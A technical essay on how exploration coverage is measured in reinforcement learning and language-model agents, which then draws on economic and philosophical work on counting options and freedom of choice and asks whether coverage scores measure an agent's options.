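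*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) adds a novelty reward that only correct answers can earn. A text encoder embeds each answer, and the reward is one minus its cosine similarity to the closest earlier or simultaneous answer to the same problem. A new state is therefore a correct solution whose wording is far from previous solutions in the encoder's space. The method does not maximize the entropy of the answers.

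*ExTra* uses entropy elsewhere, as a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next word. When no answer in a group is correct, it finds the partial solution with the lowest entropy and has the model continue from there. This selection is unrelated to covering many answers.

Hu and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and tested it on six sets of mathematical problems. Compared with GRPO, the novelty reward alone raised average accuracy by 4.0 percentage points and the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts by 4.2 points. With the continued partial solutions added, the gains were 4.9 and 6.8 points. More variety in wording alone would do little to solve additional problems, so the gain over 16 attempts suggests that the encoder distinguished some real differences in method. This evidence is indirect, because a model that is more accurate on each attempt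 will also solve more problems in 16 attempts.

In *The Model Knows Another Way*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) define coverage by how the model solves a problem rather than by how its answer reads. They cluster the model's internal activations, group the clusters into seven candidate strategies, and keep the five that both worked examples and verbal instructions can reliably elicit. During training, they give each strategy a few attempts at each problem, then allocate the rest where they expect the most useful mixture of right and wrong answers. This estimate counts strategies that the model would probably use but has not yet tried as opportunities.

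The method solved 26% of the problems that the model had initially failed, compared with 17% for GRPO, without rewarding novelty or maximizing entropy over strategies. Keeping the original model's clusters fixed avoids the drift that affects encoders during training, but it also fixes the list of strategies. The list omits any way of reasoning that no short instruction can elicit, even if the model uses it.

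### Checkpoints for language-model agents

For agents that act in text-based environments, one can write out the list of discoveries in advance. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measure Exploration Checkpoint Coverage, the share of a fixed list of checkpoints that an agent finds:

coverage = (number of checkpoints found) / (number on the list).

The checkpoints are locations, objects and affordances (valid actions, such as opening a particular drawer). A program extracts them from the environment's internal data, removes duplicates and filters them by relevance. It then searches the agent's record for them by matching text. A location counts when the agent receives its description, an object when it appears after the agent has interacted with or examined something, and an action when it succeeds.

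This score counts the checkpoints reached rather than measuring entropy, so an agent that opens one drawer fifty times and every other drawer once scores the same as one that opens each drawer equally often. That suits the purpose, since an agent needs to discover a fact only once. But each checkpoint counts equally, so a chest with eight drawers can add more to the score than a single door to another wing.

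Ye and colleagues let several models explore three text environments for up to 100 steps without a task. They then gave each model's notes to the same smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and measured how much the notes changed its success at later tasks. The table shows averages over the three environments.

| Model that explored | Checkpoint coverage | Change in later success, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 12.6% | −1.2 |
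| Qwen3-4B after task training | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

High coverage was associated with useful notes, but among the five models with coverage below one third, higher coverage was not associated with less harm. Stronger models may also write clearer notes about the same discoveries, so coverage may not explain all of the gain among the highest-coverage models.

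Training experiments provide better evidence that coverage itself is useful. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B either on tasks alone or on a mixture of tasks and exploration, with checkpoint coverage as the exploration reward. Average task success was 73.9% with task-only training and 77.2% with mixed training. Letting the agent explore before each task raised success to 79.5% after mixed training but did not help after task-only training.

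The list still misses some of what these agents learn. In one recorded run, an agent holding a book tried to pick up a laptop, failed, and concluded that it could carry only one object at a time. This limit is important for planning, but the matching rules credit only successful actions, so the failed attempt earned no credit.

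## Hand-chosen coordinates in training and in reported results

A designer who trains a robot in simulation does not need encoders or captions. The simulator stores the robot's state as a list of numbers, usually its position, body orientation, joint angles and the rates at which these change. The designer can pick a few of these numbers and compute coverage from them alone.

Researchers choose a description of the state twice. They choose the rewarded space, which determines the agent's exploration reward during training, and the reported space, in which they measure coverage afterwards, usually to compare methods. The two can differ, as in the Hopper experiment, where Seo and colleagues rewarded distances between random embeddings but reported the entropy of the joint readings.

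Hand-chosen coordinates can favour a method whether they are used in training or in reported results. Rewarding an agent for covering positions prepares it for tasks that depend on position. Reporting position coverage favours any method that makes robots travel, regardless of what robots trained by other methods have learned to do.

### Seven numbers out of 29

Mutti and colleagues chose features by hand for MEPOL, their method for maximizing a nearest-neighbour estimate of entropy. The policy receives the full state, but MEPOL estimates entropy from only some of the state's coordinates.

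| Simulated robot | Numbers in the full state | Numbers in the entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 29 | 7: position (3) and torso orientation (4) |
| Humanoid | 47 | 24: position, body orientation and all joint angles |
| HandReach, a robot hand | 63 | 24: all joint angles |

Hazan and colleagues had also reduced Ant's 29 numbers to seven: the two floor coordinates and five random mixtures of the other 27. The two sets of seven share only the floor coordinates.

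Mutti and colleagues wanted the Ant problem to be between their two-dimensional test problems and Humanoid in size. They say MEPOL could have handled more dimensions, and support this with a 200-dimensional grid world. They left features out to get reliable behaviour that people can interpret by watching it.

They give two reasons for dropping velocities. First, the readings are unstable, with sudden spikes, and can do harm unless they are normalized, which they preferred not to do. Normalizing would also have meant choosing a scale for each velocity, and the nearest-neighbour estimate is sensitive to scale. Second, the largest set of features may not be the best preparation for later tasks, especially if raising the entropy of some features lowers the entropy of others, as might happen between velocities and positions or angles.

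In a constructed example, a robot in a long corridor can move 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres per step and has 100 steps. It covers 400 metres if it always moves at top speed, and 200 metres if it uses each speed once in every ten metres. With bins ten metres long, the fast robot has about 5.3 bits of position entropy and no speed entropy, while the robot that varies its speed has 4.3 bits of position entropy and 2.3 bits of speed entropy. The entropy of position and speed together is 5.3 bits for the fast robot and 6.6 bits for the other. An agent that maximizes the combined entropy would therefore give up half the distance to vary its speed.

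Mutti and colleagues also tested how the choice of features affects later learning. They used MEPOL policies as the starting point for an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on two tasks. Ant was rewarded for getting more than seven units away from its starting point, and Humanoid for standing up from the ground. Policies trained to cover spatial coordinates alone (two for Ant, three for Humanoid) did better than policies trained on the larger feature sets in the table. The policies trained on more features also started well, but improved more slowly.

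Mutti and colleagues do not find this surprising, since spatial coordinates match the level of abstraction of the two tasks. The result supports choosing features that match the task, which does not always mean choosing fewer. For another task, in which Ant starts upside down and must learn to turn over, they used the policy trained on all seven numbers. Entropy over the floor coordinates rewards turning over only where it helps the robot walk.

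A further experiment with the robot hand used the positions of the five fingertips (15 numbers) instead of the 24 joint angles. Equal changes in a joint angle do not generally move a fingertip equal distances, so a policy that covers joint angles evenly generally covers fingertip positions unevenly. A designer has reason to prefer fingertip positions for getting the hand to touch objects and joint angles for testing the joints.

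### A prior for skills that travel

Restricting the rewarded space can also help methods that learn a set of skills. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, present a method called DIAYN, in which a second network, the discriminator, looks at each state and guesses which skill the agent is using. The agent's reward is

log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where z is the skill, p(z) is the probability of drawing it and q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives it in state s. The agent therefore earns more in states that reveal which skill it is using.

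In this work, Ant's state has 111 numbers rather than 29, and almost any of them can be used to distinguish two skills. Without further guidance, Ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curves, but it did not learn to walk in a straight line.

Eysenbach and colleagues therefore also tried giving the discriminator only a function f(s) of the state, such as the robot's centre of mass. Training maximizes the average of log q(z | f(s)). If two skills differ only in which leg the robot raises, its centre of mass is nearly the same in both, so the discriminator can tell them apart little better than chance. To earn a high reward, the skills have to move the robot to different places. Later work calls this restriction the x-y prior, after the two floor coordinates.

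They tested the prior on a task in which Ant must visit five waypoints in a fixed order, with a separate controller choosing a new skill every 100 steps. The prior improved performance, which they call unsurprising because the prior adds supervision. They did not use it in any other experiment.

Park and colleagues state that they trained METRA, their method based on temporal distance, without the x-y prior. They ran two experiments with a two-dimensional encoder, one with Ant's state as input and one with camera images of Humanoid. In both, the encoder still learned to represent the floor coordinates, whose range takes the most steps to cross.

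METRA does not need anyone to specify the coordinates, but someone still chooses how many dimensions the encoder has. Park and colleagues found that skills generally became more diverse with more dimensions. With discrete skills, the robots learned to do a backflip and hold a static posture as well as travel. A two-dimensional encoder has little capacity to represent backflips or postures, but it is well suited to an evaluation that counts the places a robot reaches on the floor.

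### Counting squares on the floor

Park and colleagues evaluate METRA this way. For Ant, Quadruped and Humanoid, they divide the floor into one-unit squares and count how many the robot enters. HalfCheetah moves only forwards and backwards, so they count one-unit intervals along its line of travel. Like the checkpoint coverage of language-model agents, this measure is a count rather than an entropy.

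In Kitchen, where a robot arm can move household objects, the metric is how many of six tasks the arm completes. The tasks involve a kettle, a microwave, a light switch, two cabinets and a burner.

Several of the methods compared with METRA reward exploration of the whole state. These methods did poorly on the number of floor squares covered with Ant and with the image-based Humanoid. Park and colleagues explain that no agent can in practice cover the infinitely many combinations of joint angles and positions, and they describe the resulting behaviour as mostly chaotic and random.

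This explanation is plausible, but it also means the count measures only part of what those methods reward. The table gives a constructed example with two robots on a floor of 16 squares. Each robot can raise or lower each of its four legs, which makes 16 postures. The walker visits every square but alternates between two postures, while the gymnast uses every posture but stays on two squares. Each robot spends equal time in each of its combinations of square and posture.

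| Constructed example | Position entropy | Posture entropy | Entropy of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 4 bits | 1 bit | 5 bits |
| Gymnast | 1 bit | 4 bits | 5 bits |

The walker covers positions better, and the gymnast covers postures better. They tie when coverage is measured over the full state, but the tie depends on the bins. If the designer halves the width of the squares, and the walker covers all 64 evenly while the gymnast stays on two, the walker leads by 7 bits to 5. If the designer keeps the original squares but distinguishes four heights for each leg, the gymnast can use 256 postures and lead by 9 bits to 5.

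Even in the same coordinates, the result depends on which runs the researchers count. Park and colleagues use three versions of their measure:

- Policy coverage counts the squares that the robot enters in 48 runs at the current stage of training, each with a randomly drawn skill.
- Queue coverage counts those from the latest 100,000 training runs.
- Total coverage counts those from all training runs so far.

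Park and colleagues compare METRA with other skill-learning methods by policy coverage, but mostly use total coverage to compare it with exploration methods. They consider total coverage more generous to exploration methods, which may visit different areas at different stages of training. In Kitchen, where coverage is measured on a list of six tasks, most methods reached the maximum total coverage. Because total coverage could not distinguish these methods, they used the other two versions of the coverage measure instead.

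Total coverage and policy coverage can differ greatly. If an agent explores the north half of a hall early in training and the south half later, its total coverage is complete although its final policy covers only half the hall. Pratticò and colleagues observed much the same in a grid of three rooms joined by corridors. Several methods visited different regions during training, but their policies at any one time often concentrated on a single region. Total coverage is the relevant measure for an engineer who wants the recorded data, while policy coverage is more relevant for someone who plans to reuse the policy.

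### Scoring a method in its own space

When the rewarded and reported spaces are the same, a method has an advantage over competitors that optimize something else. Mutti and colleagues acknowledge that readers might object to their main comparison for this reason, since it uses the entropy estimate that MEPOL maximizes. They therefore also compared MEPOL with the method of Hazan and colleagues on a measure from Hazan and colleagues' own work, the entropy of visits to a two-dimensional grid. For Ant and Humanoid, the grid covers the floor.

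| Method | Ant, entropy on the floor grid | Humanoid, entropy on the floor grid |
|---|---|---|
| MEPOL | 3.67 | 1.92 |
| Hazan and colleagues' method | 1.92 | 0.96 |
| Random policy | 1.86 | 0.84 |

MEPOL kept its lead, which partly answers the objection. But the floor coordinates are among the seven numbers whose entropy MEPOL maximizes, so the second measure is a simplified version of the first rather than an independent test. Ant's joint angles would be a harder test because they are not among those seven numbers.

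The competing method also rewarded coverage in a different space. For Ant, Mutti and colleagues tuned it to use three principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, to estimate how often the agent visits each region. Part of the gap in the table may therefore come from this choice rather than from the algorithms.

### Rooms and cells in video games

Researchers often measure exploration in video games by counting the distinct rooms visited. A popular test is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to get through a building full of traps, keys and locked doors. The room count is easy to understand, but picking up a key doesn't raise it until the player uses the key to reach a new room.

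*Go-Explore* (2019) presents a method of the same name that groups game situations into cells. The method records the cells it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. The agent gets no reward for reaching a cell, but the cells play the same role as a rewarded space because they determine which situations count as new.

The basic version forms its cells from downscaled game images. In a second version, a person uses domain knowledge to define the cells by features that matter for exploration, including the player's location. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the second version found more rooms and cells and scored far higher than the basic version, with less experience. It also outscored earlier agents that had learned from human demonstrations.

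The improvement in rooms and score is the clearer evidence, because counts of cells are not comparable between versions that define a cell differently.

Better cells may also explain only part of the improvement. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on the method, explains that when the agent decides where to return, location-based cells let it check whether it has visited the neighbouring cells. This greatly improved performance in *Montezuma's Revenge* but made little difference in *Pitfall*, another Atari game. The chosen coordinates therefore helped both by determining which situations count as new and by helping the agent choose where to return.

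With domain knowledge, the method discovered all 255 rooms of *Pitfall* and reached the end of level 3 in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Later levels are nearly identical to level 3 except for the displayed score and the random timing of events, so *Go-Explore* notes that a run would probably keep finding new rooms, cells and points forever. That is true if a room in level 5 counts as different from its copy in level 4. If the designer merged the copies, the agent would be counted as having already seen nearly everything.

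### Coverage in recent papers

Recent work has continued to use different spaces for training and for evaluation. Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Behavioral Exploration*, train a model to imitate demonstrations while taking into account which states it has already visited. For a set h of visited states, they define coverage as

cov(h) = 1 / tr[(Λ(h) + λI)⁻¹], with Λ(h) = Σ φ(s) φ(s)ᵀ.

Here φ(s) is a vector of features that describes state s, λ is a small constant, I is the identity matrix, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each state has its own feature, the formula becomes

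cov(h) = 1 / Σ 1/(N(s) + λ),

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s. With λ = 1, an agent that visits each of two states five times scores 3, and one that visits them nine times and once scores 1.67. With continuous features, the score depends on units as well. If one feature becomes a thousand times larger, its contribution to the trace almost disappears, and the score then depends on how well the agent covers the others.

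During training, the model learns which actions the demonstrators took and how much coverage resulted. Wagenmaker and colleagues then use it to generate actions that should lead to high coverage. In maze experiments with an ant robot, they report how many blocks the robot reaches in 20,000 steps and how soon it finds each of four goals. The robot reached more blocks with their method than with plain imitation and several reinforcement-learning methods.

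They point out that an agent could also try to cover every configuration of the ant's body, a far larger space. The demonstrations contain mostly ordinary walking, so the model explores the maze by walking. The demonstrations therefore narrow exploration much as the x-y prior does, without anyone having to list the relevant coordinates.

Wagenmaker and colleagues also plot the number of blocks reached against the coverage value they requested from the model, and find that changing this value adjusts how widely the robot explores. This plot is a useful check because it relates the space used in training to the space used in the reported results. In a test with a physical robot arm, they use another list and record whether the arm touches both of two objects within five attempts.

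Pratticò and colleagues train ROVER in a learned embedding space but report its coverage of grid cells. They rank methods in a single space in their main coverage comparisons, as do Wagenmaker and colleagues.

Ye and colleagues also use one fixed list of checkpoints for each text environment, while Li and colleagues report task success but not state coverage. These four papers are too few to establish what is usual in the field, but they show that two recent claims of better exploration may have little in common.

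### When position is the right measure

Hand-chosen coordinates have good arguments in their favor. People mostly want walking robots to go somewhere, and Mutti and colleagues found that training on position helped with the tasks that depended on position. The results are also easy to read, because a plot of a robot's paths across a floor shows whether it went in every direction. Nobody can inspect a distribution over 29 dimensions this way. Floor squares also stay fixed during training, unlike an encoder that keeps learning.

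The first of these arguments depends on which tasks people have in mind. Park and colleagues tested whether METRA's skills are useful on five tasks. Four require a robot to reach one or more locations, and the fifth requires HalfCheetah to jump over hurdles. METRA did best or nearly best on all five. This is evidence that METRA prepares robots for travel, but it can't independently confirm that floor squares were the right thing to count, because most of the tasks are defined by the same coordinates.

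Other tasks depend on differences that counting floor squares does not measure. A robot may have to crouch to get under a barrier or press a switch with one leg, and an agent that has practised only walking may have to learn these skills from scratch. For a robot hand fixed to a table, floor position does not vary. Le Tolguenec and colleagues' experiments also suggest that floor coverage is a limited measure. Their method, based on temporal distance, covered far more floor than APT with Ant but did worse than APT with a robot arm.

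Researchers who want to claim more than good coverage of positions can also report coverage in a second space, one that the method did not reward the agent for covering. For simulated walking robots, joint angles are easy to use because the simulator already records them. If a method leads in both spaces, the claim that it explores more widely does not depend on which one is used. If the ranking reverses, as it does for the walker and the gymnast, readers can decide which kind of coverage their own tasks require.

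## How philosophers and economists have tried to count options

Economists and philosophers had to decide what counts as a different option long before anyone trained an agent to explore, because they wanted to say when one person has more freedom of choice than another. Their measures are based on what a person could do, not on what the person does, so they apply to menus rather than to visited states. A menu, which economists call an opportunity set, is a set of alternatives from which someone can pick one.

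### Three axioms that lead to counting

Write A ≽ B if menu A offers at least as much freedom of choice as menu B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ~ B if they offer the same amount. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, propose three axioms for such a ranking:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: {x} ~ {y} for all x and y. Someone with a single option has no choice, whatever the option is.
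- Strict monotonicity: {x, y} ≻ {x} if x and y are different. Two options offer more choice than one of them alone.
- Independence: if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to two menus does not change their order.

They prove that only one transitive ranking satisfies all three. It ranks menus by their number of options.

A comparison of {train, bus} with {car, ferry} shows why. By the first axiom, {train} ~ {car}, and adding the bus to both gives {train, bus} ~ {car, bus}. Likewise, {bus} ~ {ferry}, and adding the car to both gives {car, bus} ~ {car, ferry}. The two original menus therefore offer equal freedom. Exchanging options one at a time in this way can turn any menu into any other of the same size, so all menus of the same size offer equal freedom. For menus of different sizes, adding the train and the bus to both sides of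 {car, ferry} ≻ {ferry} ranks the menu of four above the menu of three.

Pattanaik and Xu call this way of measuring freedom "naive". Van Hees (2004) explains in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that they regarded their theorem as a sort of impossibility result. Each axiom looks plausible by itself, but together they prevent the measure from taking into account what the options are, so at least one axiom must be rejected.

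### The red car and the blue car

Their own example suggests that Independence is the faulty axiom. By the first axiom, {train} ~ {blue car}. By Independence, adding a red car to both menus preserves the tie, so {train, red car} ~ {blue car, red car}, although the first menu offers more choice. Independence fails because the value of an extra option depends on what is already on the menu. Similarly, a second, almost identical train adds little to a menu that already includes a train, but the counting rule gives it as much weight as a ferry.

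Amartya Sen instead criticized counting for ignoring preferences. Under counting, a choice among three rotten meals offers as much freedom as a choice among three good ones. Several economists have since proposed rankings that depend on what people want. Van Hees replies that preferences affect the value of freedom but not how much of it someone has.

Preferences also cause a problem familiar from debates about liberty. If people were free to the extent that nothing stopped them from doing what they want, they could become freer by wanting less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) gives the example of a perfectly contented slave, who would count as perfectly free. Many philosophers therefore ask whether anything stops a person from doing what they might want to do. This includes options that nobody currently wants, but it brings back the question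 of how to count them.

### Groups of similar options, and distances

Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On diversity and freedom of choice*, start from a judgement of whether each pair of options is similar. They divide each menu into the fewest possible groups of mutually similar options and rank menus by the number of groups. The red and blue cars form one group, so {train, red car} scores 2 and {blue car, red car} scores 1. This rule violates Independence and also strict monotonicity, because adding a second car doesn't raise a menu's score.

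The rule ignores degrees of similarity. Van Hees points out that it gives both {blue train, red bus} and {blue train, red wine} a score of 2, although a train is far more like a bus than like wine.

Distances can express how much options differ. Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, calculates the diversity of a set by adding one member at a time. In the simplest version, each new member increases the total by its distance from the nearest member already present. If a single option scores zero, this rule gives a number for any menu.

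Two example menus have three options each. In the city menu {bus, tram, train}, any two options are 3 units apart. In the coast menu {red car, blue car, ferry}, the cars are 1 unit apart and the ferry is 10 units from each car. Two options count as similar if they are at most 1 unit apart.

| Rule | City menu | Coast menu |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 3 | 3 |
| Number of groups of similar options | 3 | 2 |
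| Weitzman's diversity | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 10 = 11 |

The menus have the same number of options, but the city menu has more groups of similar options and the coast menu scores higher on Weitzman's measure. Each lead depends on a number someone had to supply. If options up to 3 units apart count as similar, the city menu becomes a single group and falls behind. If the ferry is only 4 units from the cars, the coast menu's diversity drops to 5 and the city menu leads on Weitzman's measure too.

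### Why distances are hard to add up

Another problem with Weitzman's simple version is that the total can depend on the order in which one adds the options. Suppose trains leave at 8:00, 9:00 and 11:00, and distance is the difference in hours. If we start with the 8:00 train, adding the 11:00 and then the 9:00 gives 3 + 1 = 4, while adding the 9:00 and then the 11:00 gives 1 + 2 = 3. For the order to make no difference, the two largest distances among any three options must be equal, as they are in both menus in the table.

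Weitzman's general version in effect takes the order with the highest total:

V(S) = max over i of [V(S without i) + the distance from i to the rest of S].

This gives the three trains a diversity of 4. The 11:00 train adds 2 to a timetable with only the 9:00, but 3 to one with both the 8:00 and the 9:00. It adds more to the fuller timetable, which Nehring and Puppe call counterintuitive in *Diversity*.

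Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, show that a simpler procedure gives the same measure. One removes the option closest to another, records that distance, and repeats until one option is left. If several options tie for closest, their next-smallest distances decide. For the trains, one removes the 9:00 and records a distance of 1, then removes either of the others and records a distance of 3. They also derive the ranking from axioms, including a version of independence that applies only when each of the two added options is the first the procedure would remove from the enlarged menu, and both are equally far from the rest.

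Another way to use distance is Eckehard Rosenbaum's proposal to rank menus by the distance between their two most different options. This gives odd results for freedom of speech, because a country that permits only far-left and far-right opinions would score as high as one that also permits everything in between. Marlies Ahlert's measure has the same consequence, which she accepts because she thinks the permitted extremes are what mainly determine this freedom. Van Hees replies that, by this measure, a country that bans only the extreme right would have less freedom of speech than one that permits only the two extremes.

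Van Hees also tried to repair Independence directly. In his version, if two menus offer equal freedom and both gain the same option, the menu farther from the new option then offers more freedom. If one menu already offered more freedom, it still does after the addition, as long as the new option is at least as far from it as from the other menu. These conditions lead to a contradiction if the distance from a menu means the distance from its nearest member.

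Suppose the options are holidays of one, two, three or four weeks. By the first axiom, {1} ~ {4}. The three-week holiday is two weeks from {1} and one week from {4}, so adding it to both menus gives {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}. The two-week holiday is one week from the nearest member of each new menu, so adding it preserves the ranking: {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}. But adding the two-week holiday first gives {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2}, and adding the three-week holiday then gives the opposite ranking, {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}.

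Measuring from the farthest member fails in a similar way. Adding up the distances to all members avoids the contradiction but rewards near-duplicates. If trains leave at 8:00 and 18:00, a train at 13:00 adds 5 + 5 = 10 hours. A train at 7:59 adds 1 minute + 10 hours 1 minute = 10 hours 2 minutes, even though it nearly duplicates the 8:00 train. Van Hees proves that no ranking fits this way of measuring either if near-duplicates must not add more than clearly different options. The proof uses a related axiom, under which the gain from each new option depends only on its distance from the menu.

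### Diversity as a sum of attributes

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, start from what the options are like instead of how far apart they are. They list the relevant attributes and give each a weight λ. The diversity of a set S is

v(S) = Σ λ_f, summed over every attribute f that at least one member of S has.

Their standard example involves whales, rhinoceroses and sharks. Suppose being a mammal has weight 1, the features unique to whales have weight 1, those unique to rhinos have weight 1, and those unique to sharks, including being a fish, have weight 2. Each species alone scores 2. Whales and sharks together score 4, but whales and rhinos score 3, because being a mammal counts only once. A near-duplicate adds little for the same reason, and an option never adds more to a larger menu than to a smaller one contained in it.

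Nehring and Puppe also show that Weitzman's simple formula is correct exactly when the attributes form a hierarchy, meaning that for any two attributes, either nothing has both or everything with one also has the other. Biological classification forms such a hierarchy. Adding the attribute "lives in the ocean" breaks it, because whales are mammals that live in the ocean, but sharks are not mammals and rhinos do not live in the ocean.

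In general, the pairwise distances between options do not determine how diverse a set of options is. Nehring and Puppe prove this with options described by four yes-or-no characteristics. For example, the options could be flats, each with or without a lift, parking, a balcony and a garden. Suppose two menus share three flats: one with none of these features, one with a lift and parking, and one with a lift and a balcony. The fourth flat has a lift and a garden in the first menu, but parking and a balcony in the second. Any two flats on the same menu differ in exactly two features, so a rule that uses only the number of differences must rank the menus equally, even though only the first includes a garden.

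This extra information requires many weights. Any group of options might share an attribute, so ten options allow for 1,023 possible attributes, compared with at most 90 distances, counting each direction separately. The calculation becomes manageable only after someone decides which attributes matter.

Nehring and Puppe distinguish this kind of diversity from the kind that entropy measures. Adding an option to a menu never lowers v(S), whereas adding more and more copies of one species to a population does lower its entropy. They suggest a link between the two. Suppose a tourist sees k randomly chosen animals, and let p(f) be the share of animals with attribute f. The expected diversity of what the tourist sees is

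Σ λ_f [1 − (1 − p(f))^k].

With the weights above and two sightings, expected diversity is highest when sharks make up 3/7 of the animals. The same split maximizes similarity-sensitive entropy when whales and rhinos have a similarity of one half. As the number of sightings grows, expected diversity approaches v(S), however rare some of the species are. A distribution can therefore substitute for a menu if there are enough sightings, but only with respect to the listed attributes.

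### Traffic lights and religion

Philosophers had a parallel dispute about negative liberty in whole societies. Negative liberty is the absence of obstacles to action, as opposed to positive liberty, which involves control over one's own life. Counting the actions open to a person seems a natural way to measure negative liberty.

In *What's wrong with negative liberty*, first published in 1979, Charles Taylor argued against measuring freedom by counting obstructed actions. Albania's communist government had banned religion, but Britain had far more traffic lights. A Londoner who stops at ten red lights a day is held up seventy times a week, while even a devout one may attend only one service in that time. By a simple count, Albania could come out as the freer country. Taylor regarded this as absurd and concluded that people judge freedom by the significance of what they are free to do, and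 worship is far more important to many people than crossing a junction without waiting.

The count also depends on how we describe the actions. A ban on worship could count as one restriction, or as thousands if praying in each place, at each hour and with each companion is a separate action. Anyone can raise or lower the total by describing the same actions in more or less detail, as the mapmaker did by dividing rooms into tiles.

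Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) addresses both problems and defends a measure that does not weight actions by their importance. He distinguishes actions by their extension in space and time so that the total does not depend on how actions are described. Roughly, he divides space and time into equal units and identifies which physical movements are open to the person. Moving an arm across a wider space, or for longer, then counts for more, whatever the movement means.

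Carter also considers which actions a person can perform together. A robber who demands "your money or your life" leaves the victim able to keep the money or stay alive, but not both. Laws backed by punishment work in much the same way. If the penalty for worship is ten years in prison, a believer can still attend a service, but cannot also move about freely for the next ten years.

This gives a defender of Carter a reply to Taylor. A red light blocks a small range of movements for a minute, while a ban enforced by prison removes an enormous number of combinations. Albania can therefore count as less free without any judgement that religion is important. I think the reply works for Albania, but the result depends on the penalty rather than on what is banned, so a ban on golf with the same penalties, affecting as much movement, would reduce freedom just as much as a ban on worship. Taylor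 would say this is wrong. Carter can answer that the two bans are equally restrictive but one is worse.

The choice between them depends partly on which judgements a measure has to match. Carter (1992), in *The Measurement of Pure Negative Freedom*, observes that people's definitions of freedom are motivated by intuitions about how free someone is. Taylor's intuition about Albania is therefore part of the evidence, but so is the intuition that one can compare people's freedom without agreeing on what is worth doing.

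Carter wants a value-free measure because he thinks freedom has what he calls non-specific value, meaning that having options is good in a way that the value of the particular options does not fully explain. Weighting each option by its worth would leave this value out and add no information beyond a list of valuable activities.

Pellegrino, in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, denies that freedom has value of its own. He holds that freedom matters because it is a condition for performing actions, and that the value of those actions fully explains its importance. This does not show that Carter's measure is incoherent, but if Pellegrino is right, the amount of freedom it measures gives nobody a reason to want more freedom.

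One defence of non-specific value is that people do not know which options they will later need. This is a good reason to keep options open, but it only weakly supports measuring them by physical extent. That measure assumes that equal extents of movement are about equally likely to contain the valuable action, which is the principle of indifference applied to space and time. Yet valuable actions such as signing a contract or casting a vote take only a few centimetres of movement.

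### Where judgements of importance come in

Taylor's view requires a ranking of human purposes, and the attribute approach requires weights on the attributes. Nehring and Puppe acknowledge this and allow the weights to express either a valuation or a measurement. With so many weights, it is hard to claim that they come from the options themselves.

Distances and similarities can depend on what someone considers important, even though they look more like facts. Bossert and colleagues treat similarity as a matter of objective judgement or social norms rather than individual opinion, and say they measure diversity without deciding whether it is desirable. But to judge whether two political parties are similar, they would compare the parties' positions on important issues such as taxes, education and defence. A voter who cares only about religious schooling would pick different issues and get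 different distances. Public agreement can settle which issues to use, but that is still a judgement about what is important.

Counting options implicitly judges how similar they are. Van Hees proves that counting satisfies his distance-sensitive axioms only if every two options are equally far apart. Someone who counts a red car, a blue car and a train as three options therefore treats a difference in colour as equal to the difference between road and rail.

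Carter's measure has the best claim to avoiding judgements of importance, because it uses only physical movements and which of them a person can combine. It still depends on a reference measure, the volume of space and time, and it gives equal volumes the same weight whether they contain a prayer or a round of golf.

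## Whether a coverage score can measure an agent's options or power

A menu lists options directly, but reading a coverage score as a measure of options requires an argument that connects what an agent did with what it could have done. It goes roughly like this:

1. An agent's options are the states it can bring about.
2. Each of these states counts as much as any other.
3. An agent that maximizes coverage visits the states it can bring about, so its visits reveal them.

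If a coverage score measures an agent's options, an agent with a high score has many options. The claim about visits is the easiest to test because it predicts what a coverage-maximizing agent will do.

### Outcomes the agent does not choose

A trapdoor that drops an agent into a random room gives the agent as high a coverage score as a free choice of rooms would. Viteri and colleagues describe an agent that prefers the random outcome because it maximizes entropy.

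The agent starts in state S and chooses either TEST or RANDOM, after which it stays wherever it lands. It doesn't know which of two possible worlds it is in. TEST leads to state A in one world and to state B in the other, so the agent learns which world it is in. RANDOM leads to A or B with equal probability in both worlds, so the agent learns nothing.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the starting state gets 10% of the weight. TEST puts the other 90% on a single state, for an entropy of 0.47 bits. RANDOM splits the 90% evenly between A and B, for 1.37 bits. If the agent chooses TEST with probability p, its entropy is

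h(γ) + γ h((1 + p)/2),

where h(u) is the entropy of a split into shares u and 1 − u. This is highest at p = 0, so an optimal agent never chooses TEST. Afterwards it can guess what TEST would have shown no better than by tossing a coin, however long it waits.

In either world, the agent can reliably bring about only one of the two final states. Yet RANDOM gives the final state an entropy of 1 bit, the same as if the agent could choose freely between A and B.

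The preference for RANDOM comes from averaging over runs. In any single run the agent ends in one state and stays there, so both actions give an entropy of 0.47 bits. Scoring each run separately would remove the preference for RANDOM, but the agent would still have no reason to choose TEST.

Viteri and colleagues find a milder version of the problem in the maximum occupancy principle, an objective that rewards the entropy of the agent's actions plus the entropy of what follows each action. In a similar example, the best policy chooses the informative action one time in three. It gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third, counting the two random results separately.

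The states an agent visits can also understate what it could do. Training for coverage is meant to prevent this, but the training can fail. In Le Tolguenec and colleagues' experiments, the simulated robot Ant covered far more floor with one version of their method than with the other, although it had the same body and the same floor, and therefore the same options.

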